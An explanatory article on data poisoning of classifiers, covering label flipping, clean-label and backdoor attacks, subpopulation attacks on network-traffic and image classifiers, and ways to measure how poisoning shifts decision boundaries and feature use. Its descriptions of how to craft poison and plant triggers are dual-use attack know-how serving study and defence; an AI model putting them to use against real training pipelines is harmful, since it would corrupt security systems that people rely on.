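# How data poisoning changes the inside of a classifier, and why accuracy alone does not show it

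## What is data poisoning, and what can be examined inside a simple classifier?

Data poisoning is the corruption of training data so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly. The attacker changes some of the training examples but leaves the training procedure and the finished model alone. The risk arises wherever a system trains on data its owner doesn't control, such as a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail or a malware detector that retrains on files submitted by strangers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter by writing spam that contained long runs of words common in legitimate mail. After training on it, the filter began to block legitimate mail too.

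### A two-feature example

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of examples labeled by class. Suppose a company wants to screen network connections. For each connection, it records two features, the number of connection attempts the sender made in the past minute and the kilobytes the sender transferred. An analyst then labels the connection benign or malicious. The training set holds 200 connections, half of each class. The benign senders made at most 20 attempts and transferred at least 20 kilobytes, averaging 10 attempts and 40 kilobytes. The malicious senders were scanning for open ports, so they made many attempts and transferred little data. They made at least 28 attempts and transferred at most 14 kilobytes, averaging 50 attempts and 10 kilobytes.

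The feature space has these features as its axes. Here it is a plane, and each connection is a point in it. Training produces a rule that assigns a class to every point in the plane, including the large areas with no training connections. The points assigned to one class form that class's decision region, and the decision boundary is the line or curve where two regions meet. If *a* stands for attempts and *v* for kilobytes, one boundary that works is the line 4*a* − 3*v* = 45. The value of 4*a* − 3*v* is −80 for the average benign connection and 170 for the average malicious one, so they fall on opposite sides of the line. Many other lines would also classify all 200 connections correctly, but they divide the gap between the two groups differently, and a new connection may well fall in that gap.

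Real traffic data has more features. *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Birmingham City University (Paracha, 2025), uses four public datasets with between 45 and 78 features. We can't draw a boundary in that many dimensions, but the same definitions apply.

The boundary also distinguishes poisoning from evasion, the other well-studied attack on classifiers. Cinà's *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* illustrates both with an animal classifier. In evasion, the attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a parrot until it crosses into the region for dogs, but the boundary does not move. In poisoning, the attacker moves the boundary during training, so an unaltered picture falls on the wrong side.

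### How attackers corrupt training data

Label flipping changes the labels of examples but not their features. An attacker might relabel 20 of the malicious connections as benign without changing their attempts or kilobytes. Cinà traces the technique to Biggio and colleagues, who used it against support vector machines, and adds that random flips can do far less damage than the most damaging set of flips. Finding that set is NP-hard, and no efficient exact method is known, so attackers who want to do more damage than random flips would cause use heuristics.

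In feature alteration, the attacker changes an example's measurements but keeps its label. This suits settings where someone else does the labelling. In malware detection, for example, NIST notes that attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but the labels come from antivirus signatures or some other outside process. Poisoning that leaves the labels unchanged is usually called clean-label poisoning.

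An attacker may also inject new examples. The poisoning rate, written ρ, is the share of training examples that are corrupt. Flipping 20 labels in a set of 200 examples gives ρ = 10%. Adding 20 corrupt examples to that set instead gives 20/220, or about 9.1%, because the training set grows.

A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger pattern, and it barely changes how the classifier handles ordinary inputs. An attacker plants one by adding the pattern to some training examples and giving them a label of the attacker's choice. In the traffic example, the attacker might add scans that transfer exactly 13 kilobytes, all labelled benign, and later send real scans of exactly 13 kilobytes. Images offer more room to hide a trigger. Cinà distinguishes patch triggers, which overwrite a small block of the picture; functional triggers, which blend into all of it; and semantic triggers, such as sunglasses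 on a face.

Stronger attacks compute their poison instead of guessing it. Cinà writes the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

max over δ of L(V, θ\*), where θ\* = argmin over θ of L(D ∪ D_p(δ), θ)

Here D is the clean training data, D_p(δ) is the poisoned data after the attacker applies the changes δ, V is a separate set of clean examples, θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its error. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the parameters that best fit the mixture of clean and poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the δ that gives those parameters the highest error on V. Solving both problems takes a lot of computation, since in principle every candidate δ requires training the model again.

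### What the attacker wants and knows

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower clean accuracy, the share of uncorrupted test examples that the model classifies correctly. Security writers also call it an availability attack because enough errors make a classifier unusable. A targeted attack aims to change the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs, such as the scans from one machine, without affecting the rest. Subpopulation attacks, as NIST calls them, fall between the two and aim at every example that shares certain features.

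An indiscriminate attack has to change predictions across a good fraction of the data, so it must change the model substantially, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out. The paper considers how an attacker with only 1% of the training data could raise test error by 10%. A targeted attack may only need to shift the decision boundary near one point. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) illustrates the difference by showing the clean boundary next to the boundary under each type of attack.

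Writers classify backdoors differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats them as a special case of targeted poisoning, while *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives them their own category. The choice of category matters little. In practice, backdoors differ from other targeted poisoning because the attacker must tamper with both the training data and, later, the input that carries the trigger.

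Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In the scheme NIST uses, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings; a black-box attacker knows little or nothing; and a grey-box attacker falls in between. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the grey-box example of an attacker who has a pretrained network but not the data the victim will use to fine-tune it. Researchers apply these terms differently. Cinà and colleagues count an attacker as black-box if they gather similar data, train a surrogate (a stand-in for the victim's model), and transfer the resulting poison to the real target, whereas others would call that attacker grey-box.

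It is clearer to list what the attacker knows, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) does: only the training data; the training data, model and training procedure; or all of these and the test data. This list still leaves out access, meaning what the attacker can change. An attacker who flips labels at random needs to know nothing about the model, but at ρ = 25% they must be able to change a quarter of the training labels, which is a strong assumption.

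### Six classifiers and their readable internals

Paracha studied six standard classifiers and sorted them into parametric methods, which compress the training data into a fixed number of parameters, and non-parametric methods, whose structure depends on the training data. The division is a rough guide to where to look for changes, but the support vector machine can be placed in either group. The thesis lists it as non-parametric in the background chapter and as parametric in the results. A linear support vector machine has one weight per feature, while a version with a curved boundary keeps some of the training points.

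A linear support vector machine computes *w·x* + *b*, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and uses the sign of the result to assign the class. Training picks the line that separates the two classes with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training points, called the support vectors. If the support vectors in the traffic data are a benign connection at (20, 20) and a malicious one at (28, 14), they are 10 units apart. The boundary 4*a* − 3*v* = 45 runs midway between them, at a right angle to the segment joining them, so the margin is 5. In the usual scaling, the weights are 0.16 for attempts and −0.12 for kilobytes, and the margin equals 1 divided by the length of the weight vector, 1/0.2. Where classes overlap, a soft margin allows some points on the wrong side, with a penalty that the user sets. An analyst can read the weights,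 the margin and the list of support vectors from the trained model. With a curved boundary, the weights no longer correspond to single features, so the support vectors are more useful to examine.

A decision tree divides the feature space with one threshold at a time. At each node, training compares candidate features and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the purest groups. Purity is often measured by Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It is 0.5 for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a single class. In the traffic data, the split "attempts ≤ 24" reduces impurity from 0.5 to 0. Feature importance is a score for how much a classifier relies on a feature. For trees, it is usually calculated by adding up the impurity removed by each feature's splits, weighted by the number of examples involved, and scaling the totals to sum to 1. Here, attempts scores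 1 and kilobytes scores 0. The split "kilobytes ≤ 17" would have separated the classes just as well, and the scores would have been swapped if training had broken the tie the other way. Importance therefore depends on which tree training builds, and a change in it doesn't necessarily mean that the features have become more or less informative.

A random forest trains many such trees, each on a random resample of the training set and considering a random subset of features at each split. It returns the class that most trees choose. An analyst can examine the vote counts as well as the splits and averaged importances. If 98 of 100 trees call one connection malicious and only 51 call another malicious, both get the same label, but the second label would flip if two of those 51 trees changed their votes. The vote counts can therefore shift before any prediction changes.

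The k-nearest neighbours method has essentially no training stage. It stores the training set, finds the *k* stored points nearest to a new input, and returns the majority label among them. One can inspect the neighbourhood of any input to see which stored examples voted, how far away they are and how the vote split, though there are no weights to inspect. A flipped label on one of these examples appears directly as one of the votes.

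Gaussian naive Bayes describes each class by its share of the training set and by a mean and a variance for each feature. To classify a new input, it multiplies each class's share by the height of each feature's bell curve at the observed value, and picks the class with the largest product. This treats the features as independent within a class. With two classes and two features, the model has only ten numbers, so the effect of poisoning can be calculated by hand. If 20 typical malicious connections are relabelled benign, the benign share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the benign mean for attempts from 10 to about 16.7.

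The perceptron, the simplest neural network, computes the same kind of weighted sum as a linear support vector machine, but its training does not maximize the margin and may stop at any line that separates the classes. A multilayer perceptron adds hidden layers between input and output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called hidden activations, form the learned representation, which is a new set of coordinates for each input. The last layer draws straight boundaries between the classes in these coordinates. All the weights and activations can be inspected, but a single hidden weight means little on its own, unlike a linear classifier's weight on "attempts".

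### Two meanings of a disrupted feature space

*Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2024) says its attack "changes the feature space of the part of the dataset", but the printed algorithm only flips the labels of selected training examples, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The same group's *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack* (2024) also says it manipulates feature spaces, by "misplacing outliers", but it changes only the labels of the points farthest from a surrogate model's decision boundary.

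Label flipping can change how the classifier divides the feature space into regions, and "disruption of the feature space" is usually best understood in that sense. The phrase is wrong if taken literally, because flipping a label leaves the axes and the points where they were. For example, a connection with 50 attempts and 10 kilobytes stays at (50, 10) when its label is flipped. Feature alteration does move points. If the attacker edits that record to 15 attempts and 30 kilobytes, the training set has one fewer point among the scans and one more in the benign region.

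Neural networks complicate the picture, since training can move points in the learned representation even when the inputs stay fixed. The best illustration comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They wanted a network to misclassify one target image *t*, and they made a poison image *p* by starting from a harmless base image *b* of another class and solving

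p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the learned representation in the last layer before the output. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in that representation. The second, with a strength set by β, keeps it looking like the base image, so that a human will give it the base label.

In one experiment, researchers froze every layer of a large pretrained network except the last and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish, with a single poison image in the training set. Over 1,099 runs, each with a different target, the attack always succeeded, and the boundary in the learned representation rotated by 23 degrees on average. In another experiment, they trained all layers of a smaller network, and the boundary barely turned, even with 50 poison images. Their plots for a single poison image show that the early layers changed instead, moving the poison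 back among the images of its labelled class. An analyst who compared only the final boundaries would have missed this change in the second network.

The experiments also differ in architecture, images and number of poisons, so they do not isolate the effect of freezing. The mechanism is still hard to doubt, because frozen layers cannot change how they represent an image. It also implies that label flipping can both move the representations and redraw the regions in a multilayer network, since the hidden layers train on the false labels too. In the classifiers without hidden layers, false labels can only redraw the regions.

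### What "behavioural analysis" covers

The Birmingham researchers call their approach behavioural analysis. Paracha defines it as the study of how poisoning changes a model's classification behaviour, and lists the "feature importance score, decision boundary, k-neighbors, and individual algorithm properties" as things to examine. "Behaviour" here covers the model's internals as well as familiar scores such as accuracy and the false positive rate, though the word ordinarily suggests outputs alone. Paracha and colleagues include the internals because, they argue, previous studies recorded falls in performance but could not explain why different models respond so differently to the same data at the same poisoning rate.

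Their table of internals is more mixed than the definition suggests. Eight of its eleven entries describe the trained model, including the support vector machine's margin, the tree's importances and the perceptron's weights. Another, "asymmetric features space", describes the dataset. The remaining two are the *k* of nearest neighbours and the number of trees in the forest, which the experimenter fixes before training, so poison cannot change them. Varying them to see whether the damage shrinks is a useful test of a possible remedy, but it does not show what the poison did inside the model. Behavioural analysis in the stricter sense compares the regions, parameters and feature use of a clean and a poisoned model, as well as their scores.

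## What does accuracy fail to show about a poisoned classifier?

Most poisoning studies report how far clean accuracy falls, which is a sensible measure when the attacker wants to make a classifier useless. The case for behavioural analysis starts from four criticisms of this measure. First, accuracy is an average, so a classifier can do much worse on a small group of inputs without its accuracy changing much. Second, testers compute accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it misses damage that only the attacker's inputs trigger. Third, it doesn't show what changed in the model. Fourth, it doesn't explain why two classifiers trained on the same poison lose different amounts of accuracy. All four criticisms are correct, but better output scores address some of them, so not all four justify examining the model's internals.

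### Damage to a small group

Suppose the company in the traffic example tests its classifier on 10,000 connections. Of these, 2,000 are malicious, including 100 slow port scans. The clean model classifies 9,800 connections correctly, including every slow scan. The poisoned model misses every slow scan and otherwise gives the same answers. Accuracy falls from 98% to 97%. Recall, the share of malicious connections that the model catches, falls by five percentage points overall and from 100% to 0% on slow scans.

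The arithmetic is general. If π_g is the share of the test set that belongs to group *g*, and ΔA_g is the change in accuracy on that group, the change in overall accuracy is

ΔA = Σ π_g ΔA_g

Errors on a group that makes up 1% of the test set can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, and gains elsewhere can cancel that drop. If the poisoned model misclassified 100 connections that the clean model got right, but corrected 100 of the clean model's 200 errors, accuracy would stay at 98% even though the two models would disagree on 200 connections, or 2% of the test set.

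Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed an attack to produce this pattern. The attacker picks a group, either by matching features such as education, race and gender, or by clustering examples in a neural network's learned representation. The attacker takes examples of that group from a separate dataset, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The attack's size, α, is the number of poison examples per clean member of the group. The poisoning rate for the whole training set, ρ, stays small. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on unseen members of the group, and collateral damage is the rise on everything else.

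One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker divided the 25,000 training images into 100 clusters. At α = 1, the error rate of a large pretrained network rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points in the five worst-hit clusters and by 1.3 points elsewhere. Those five clusters averaged about 181 images each, or 0.7% of the training set. If they were equally rare in the test set, each attack lowered overall accuracy by about 1.7 points, mostly by adding errors outside the cluster it targeted.

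These figures are for the worst-hit groups, selected after the attack, so an attacker targeting a particular group should expect less damage. When Jagielski and colleagues chose the clusters with a different network from the one under attack, target damage in the worst five fell to about 16 points. Some of the test groups also look very small. In a face dataset, accuracy on the worst-hit group, Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, fell by exactly 40 points at all three attack sizes, which suggests that the group had only a handful of test images. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested many groups in a census dataset against stronger attacks and still found that their vulnerability varied widely, so the effect is not confined to tiny groups or to one dataset.

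A theorem in the 2020 paper helps explain why so little poison is enough. It applies to learners that decide how to treat each group from that group's training examples alone, which is roughly how nearest neighbours works. If *n* training examples fall into *k* groups, the smallest group has at most *n/k* members. An attacker can therefore add at most *n/k* mislabelled examples and give that group as many false labels as true ones. The learner then has less than a 50% chance of returning the model it would have learned from clean data. With 100 groups, the attacker needs to add at most 1% of the size of the clean training set. The theorem assumes that nobody checks the labels, because a person who did could tell the true ones from the false.

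In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao tried to make a network already trained on CIFAR-10 misclassify trucks and nothing else. They retrained it on a set in which half the images were poison. They altered each poison truck to raise the network's truck score and lower its airplane score, then labelled it "airplane". They altered poison images from the other nine classes to raise the score for the true class, and kept their true labels. For comparison, they tried plain label flipping, first on all the poison images and then only on the trucks.

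| Attack | Accuracy lost on trucks (points) | Largest loss on another class (points) | Average loss over ten classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip all poison labels | 18.4 | 32.7 | 14.9 |
| Flip truck labels only | 8.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Altered images | 51.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Going by averages worked out from the published class figures, flipping every label lowered overall accuracy nearly three times as much as altering the images did, but it harmed the truck class far less. Accuracy on airplanes rose by 7 points under the altered images, which offset some of the overall loss. The experiment shows that concentrated damage is possible, but few attackers could corrupt half of a training set, so it gives little indication of how much poisoning such damage requires. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Zhao and Lao added 100 poison images to 1,000 clean ones, and accuracy on the victim class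 fell by 62 points. That drop alone would lower overall accuracy by about 0.06 points.

### Damage that ordinary tests miss

With a backdoor, the damaged group may not appear in the test set, so π_g is zero. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in classifiers that detect botnet traffic. Their attacker can add traffic to the training data but can't change any labels. The attacker first identifies the eight most important features, for instance by training a decision tree on a small dataset of their own. They choose values for those features near the top of the range seen in malicious traffic, find the real malicious sample closest to those values, and extract the run of connections that produced it. They then replay those connections among benign traffic, which enters the training set with its correct benign label. Later, adding the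 same connections to malicious traffic triggers the backdoor, and the classifier labels that traffic benign.

At ρ = 0.1%, up to 70% of the triggered malicious samples got past a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small trees trained one after another. At ρ = 1%, this share reached 95%. Severi and colleagues counted only samples that the clean model had caught, which excludes misses that would have happened without the attack. They also measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. On clean data, it changed by less than 0.037 on average.

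Accuracy would have been a poor guide even without an attack. Before any poisoning, the neural network had an accuracy of 99.9% but missed 11.3% of the botnet samples. Its precision and recall imply that botnet samples made up no more than about 1% of the test data, so a model that labeled everything benign would have been about 99% accurate. F1 is a better measure for such imbalanced data, but it doesn't track the backdoor's success either. Another experiment used features from an autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its input. Raising ρ from 1% to 10% in that experiment increased the attack success rate from 6.6% to 63.4%, while the change in F1 went from 0.003 to 0.007.

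The "Poison Frogs" attack of Shafahi and colleagues reduced accuracy even less. In the dog-and-fish experiment, a single poison image was enough to make the network misclassify the target image. Accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2 points on average and 0.4 at worst, a net loss of about two images on a test set of 1,099, or four in the worst case. The network's median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%.

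Poison can also be present before it changes any prediction. Suppose a scan's five nearest neighbours are all labelled malicious. If an attacker flips two of those labels, the vote goes from 5–0 to 3–2 and the answer stays the same, but one more flip reverses it. *The robustness of popular multiclass machine learning models* describes a form of label flipping that can leave poison dormant in the data until enough has built up to do serious damage. An anomaly filter would find about a quarter of this poison on average.

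Suppose an attacker adds one connection labelled benign to the original traffic data used to train a support vector machine. The connection has 24 attempts and 17 kilobytes, which puts it in the middle of the gap between the classes. The boundary shifts from 4*a* − 3*v* = 45 to 4*a* − 3*v* = 57.5, and the margin halves from 5 to 2.5. The classifier still gets all 200 original connections right, and its training accuracy stays at 100%, so accuracy doesn't show that the malicious connections nearest the boundary are now half as far from it. The same connection hardly affects Gaussian naive Bayes, where the benign mean for attempts goes from 10 to about 10.1.

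### Similar scores, different changes

Similar losses of accuracy can come from different kinds of error. Paracha and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in BotDroid, a dataset of Android botnet software. The perceptron's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 86.2%, and the decision tree's from 97.8% to 88.1%. The poisoned perceptron missed 25% of the malicious samples and raised false alarms on 4.7% of the benign ones, while the poisoned tree missed 9.1% and raised false alarms on 14.2%. This difference would matter a great deal to a security team, which could find it by measuring recall and the false positive rate, without inspecting the perceptron's weights or the tree's splits.

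The end-to-end experiments by Shafahi and colleagues give a better reason to examine a classifier's internal representations. When they trained every layer, a single poison image failed because the early layers learned to separate it from the target. To prevent this, they blended the target into each poison image at 30% opacity and used 50 poison images made from different base images. The network then had difficulty separating the target from so many varied images containing traces of it. With birds as targets and dogs as the base class, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Training had moved the target to the base class in the learned representation.

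The fully trained network and the network with frozen layers look much the same from their outputs, since each gives a single image the wrong class. But poisoning altered the early layers of the first and rotated the boundary in the second, which probably matters for repair. Retraining the last layer on clean data should undo the rotated boundary, but it would leave the altered early layers as they were.

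### Had earlier studies explained the damage?

In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) flipped 10% and then 20% of the labels for eight malware classifiers and compared accuracy, precision and recall. Paracha and colleagues cite this study as an example of earlier work that left the differences between classifiers unexplained. The criticism is fair in that such scores can be used to rank classifiers but can't explain what makes one more fragile than another.

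*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) derived how the parameters of a support vector machine respond to a poison point. The Birmingham group is therefore wrong to call its own work, twelve years later, the "first to study and analyze the disruption of the classification mechanism".

Training gives each point a weight α between 0 and a cap *C*. Points safely on the correct side of the margin get a weight of 0 and have no influence on the boundary. Points exactly on the margin get a weight in between, and points inside the margin or on the wrong side get *C*. The classifier's score for an input *x* is

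f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class, K measures the similarity of two points, and *b* is a constant. Now suppose the attacker moves the poison point slightly. In the new solution, the points on the margin must still lie on it, and the weights of the two classes must still balance. These conditions determine how every α and the constant *b* must change. For the constant, the result is

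∂b/∂u = −(α_c / ζ) vᵀ ∂Q_sc/∂u

Here *u* is the position of the poison point, α_c is its weight, and Q_sc holds its similarities to the points on the margin, with signs set by the labels. The terms *v* and ζ depend only on the points on the margin. The equation for the other weights also contains the factor α_c, so a poison point with zero weight has no effect, even if it is moved slightly. This is why a large amount of poison in one place can leave a support vector machine unchanged, while a single point elsewhere can degrade it.

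The formula holds only while no point changes category, for example by moving off the margin. Biggio and colleagues therefore moved the poison in small steps and retrained after each one. To check the method, they used artificial data with two features and computed the error for a poison point at every position in a square region. Their search ended at a good local maximum. They also trained linear classifiers on 100 images of handwritten digits. In the runs they show, a single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knew the training data, which they admit is usually unrealistic, but the explanation of the damage doesn't depend on that assumption.

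There are other precedents. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) proposed a correction to the similarity matrix that makes support vector machines more robust to manipulated training data. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues measured how far a network's decision boundary rotated. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measured how quickly a model learns a backdoor and how far its parameters move in the process.

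The 2012 paper dealt only with support vector machines and "Poison Frogs" only with neural networks. Paracha and colleagues made a useful comparison by applying the same random label flips to six kinds of classifier and examining the internals of each. But a list of internal changes doesn't yet explain why one classifier lost more accuracy than another. For that, the changes would have to predict which classifier loses most, as α_c predicts whether a poison point can have any effect.

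### How far better output scores can go

Much of the damage described so far can be seen without looking inside the model. A table of errors by class would reveal the attack on trucks, since accuracy on that class fell by 50 percentage points. *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022) flipped labels to get malware accepted as benign, and the extra false negatives lowered recall. When poison targets a known class, inspecting the weights would probably add little to detecting the harm.

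Subpopulations are harder to test because the tester has to know which groups to check. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that a varied and carefully annotated validation set might catch their attack if someone has anticipated the group. That is feasible for groups defined by education, race and gender, but much less so for clusters in a learned representation, which may have no name. Those clusters also made better targets. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, damage in the worst five cases was 32.7 points for clusters taken from the network's last layer, against 18.7 points for clusters of the raw input. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later study of subpopulation attacks, also uses clusters in the learned representation as one way to define groups. A tester has to look inside a network to find such groups, even if the score is an ordinary error rate.

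The attack success rate is the right output score for backdoors and attacks on a single input. Researchers can calculate it because they planted the trigger or chose the target, but the owner of a poisoned model usually doesn't know the trigger or the target. Comparing the model's predictions with those of an older, trusted model would help if the target were among the test inputs, as it was in the dog-and-fish experiment, but an ordinary test set won't contain a trigger that the attacker invented.

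In principle, enough queries would reveal any change in a classifier's decision regions, because its outputs define those regions. With two features, a 100 by 100 grid of queries gives a good map. With 45 features, the fewest in the Birmingham datasets, trying just two values of each would take about 35 trillion queries. Reading the weights of a linear classifier takes far less work, because they give the whole boundary at once. A neural network's boundary can't be read from its weights this way, and an analyst still has to choose which parts of the input space to examine.

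Predicted classes can't reveal some facts about a classifier, however many queries one makes, such as which layers of a network changed or which training points determine a support vector machine's boundary. Vote counts and confidence scores are a borderline case because many classifiers return them with the predicted class. None of these facts shows by itself that a model has become harmful.

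## Which measurements show how decision regions and feature use have changed?

Behavioural analysis usually needs a clean model trained in the same way as the poisoned one. Researchers who plant the poison themselves have both. An owner whose data was poisoned by someone else may have only the poisoned model, and is then limited to tools that work with a single model or the training set.

When a classifier uses only two features, a plot is enough to show how its decision regions have changed. The SecML software tutorial *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models* trains a support vector machine with a curved boundary on 100 points. An attack then adds 20 computed poison points, and accuracy on 100 test points falls from 94% to 88%. Plots of the plane, coloured by predicted class, show where the boundary moved. With more features, analysts have to summarise the change in numbers.

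### Decision regions

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the clean model f_c and the poisoned model f_p give different answers. For inputs x₁ to x_m, it is

D = (1/m) Σ 1[f_c(xᵢ) ≠ f_p(xᵢ)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. This works for any classifier and needs no labels. On a labelled test set, accuracy can't change by more than D, because where the models agree they are both right or both wrong. It can change by much less if new errors and corrections cancel.

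D, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, depends heavily on which inputs are used. Suppose a classifier on the unit square assigns class A to every point with x below 0.5, and poisoning moves the boundary to x = 0.6. The strip between the two boundaries covers 10% of the square, so D is 10% for inputs spread evenly over the square. But if only 1% of the test data lies in the strip, D on the test set is 1%, and accuracy changes by at most one percentage point. The 1% figure describes ordinary use, while the 10% figure is more relevant when an attacker can choose inputs freely.

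Each class's share of the space is the volume of its decision region divided by the total volume. Class A's share rises here from 50% to 60%, which shows that the poison shifted the classifier towards A. An analyst can estimate a share by classifying random points and counting how many are assigned to the class; 10,000 points give a standard error of about half a percentage point. A class's share stays the same if its region gains as much volume as it loses. If the boundary turned from x = 0.5 to y = 0.5, for example, class A would still cover half the square, although half the square would have changed class.

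Random points are a poor choice when there are many features, since most of them resemble no real input. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, proved that a sufficiently smooth network gives nearly the same output for most images made of random pixels. They therefore sampled near real data, classifying 2,500 points on each of 500 planes, with each plane passing through three training images. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on which two models agree, and subtracting it from 1 gives a disagreement rate. Two copies of one network trained on the same clean images from different random starts agreed on only about 84% of the points, so a disagreement rate is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

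Analysts can use the same planes to count fragments, which are connected pieces of a decision region. One can travel between any two points in a fragment without changing class. In the traffic example, if an attacker flips the label of one scan surrounded only by other scans, nearest neighbours with *k* = 1 has a benign island around that point. With *k* = 5 the island disappears, because four correct votes outnumber the false one. A linear classifier always has exactly two regions, so its count can't change.

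Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels and trained networks of different widths. The number of decision-region fragments peaked sharply in networks just large enough to fit the training data. Much wider networks also learned almost all of the wrong labels, but with far fewer fragments. The fragment count therefore depends on network size as well as on the poison, so comparisons of the count have to use networks of the same size.

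Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, also found more fragments after corrupting 10% of the labels. They proposed a second measure, the share of a plane through three training images that lies in regions containing none of them. On the held-out tasks of a benchmark for predicting the gap between training and test performance, this share scored 25.9 and the plain count 17.0. The higher score is a good reason to report the size of fragments as well as their number.

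Counting a decision region's pieces on a plane can mislead, because pieces that look separate on the plane may be connected outside it. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network in which paths within the "ship" region connected every pair of correctly classified ship images in the test set. A count also doesn't measure shape. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) illustrates a network whose regions changed because of outliers in the training data. A count would detect the separate piece that one class gained but not the bulges that two others grew.

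A slice can also hide how close the boundary is. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) describes a network that fitted some wrong labels on example data with three features. Every point on the plotted plane could change class if it moved by less than 0.04 along the third axis, which the plot doesn't show.

Boundary distance measures this directly. For a linear classifier, the distance from a point *x* is

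d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

In the traffic example, the average malicious connection starts 25 units from the boundary. The single poison point in the middle of the gap halves the margin but leaves that connection 22.5 units away. An average over the training set would mostly reflect such distant points, so the lower percentiles are more informative. Recording transfers in bytes instead of kilobytes would change all these distances, so analysts should put the features on a common scale before measuring them.

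Finding the shortest distance to a curved boundary requires a search. Somepalli and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary along ten random directions from each image and averaged the results. This overestimates the shortest distance, and the error grows with the number of features *p*. If the boundary is flat, about two thirds of the random directions that reach it do so at more than √p times the shortest distance, which is 6.7 times for 45 features.

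In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used optimisation to find, for each of 100 test images, the shortest change that alters the prediction, then the shortest one at a right angle to it, and so on. The distance grew slowly and smoothly over 50 such directions, so an image is close to the boundary in many directions, which the nearest distance alone does not show. The training method affected the distances much more than the network's architecture did, which is another reason to train the clean and poisoned models identically.

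For linear classifiers, the angle between the clean and poisoned weight vectors shows how far the boundary has turned:

cos θ = (w_c · w_p) / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_p‖)

The angle between the weight vectors before and after poisoning does not detect boundary shifts that leave the direction of w unchanged. In both the unit square and the traffic example, the boundary moves but the angle is zero, so the analyst should also report the change in *b*/‖w‖.

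Paracha and colleagues did not report angles, but their table of feature scores for support vector machines can be used to estimate them. The table gives three scores per model, and their squares always add up to between 0.97 and 1, which suggests that the scores are the absolute values of weights scaled to length 1. If so, flipping 15% of the labels turned the boundary by at least 22 degrees on CTU-13, 26 on BotDroid, 30 on CIC-IDS-2017 and 44 on UNSW-NB15. These are minimums because restoring the missing signs could only increase the angles. The paper describes the effect on these scores and on the boundary as "minimal", which seems inconsistent with turns of that size. The harm from such a turn still depends on where the data lie.

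### Feature use

For impurity-based importance, the total for feature *j* before scaling is

I_j = Σ (n_t / n) ΔG_t

The sum runs over the nodes *t* that split on feature *j*, n_t is the number of training examples reaching node *t*, and ΔG_t is the drop in Gini impurity there. These scores require no extra computation, but they apply only to trees and forests, and they use the training labels, including the false ones.

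The traffic tree shows why that matters. On clean data it splits only on attempts, so kilobytes has an importance of 0. Suppose an attacker flips 20 of the 100 malicious labels. Impurity at the root is then 0.48, and the split on attempts removes 0.32 of it. If the tree keeps growing until every leaf is pure, further splits remove the remaining 0.16 by separating the flipped points from the rest. If all those splits used kilobytes, its importance would rise from 0 to 0.33, even though kilobytes only helps the tree memorise false labels.

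Permutation importance avoids this by using test data. One measures accuracy, shuffles the values of feature *j* among the test examples, and measures accuracy again:

P_j = A − A_j

where A_j is the average accuracy over several shuffles. It works for any classifier. For the clean traffic tree, attempts scores about 0.5, because shuffling it reduces the tree to guessing, and kilobytes scores 0. For the poisoned tree, kilobytes would still score close to 0 if the flips were random. The benign pockets follow no real pattern, so shuffling moves about as many malicious connections out of them as into them.

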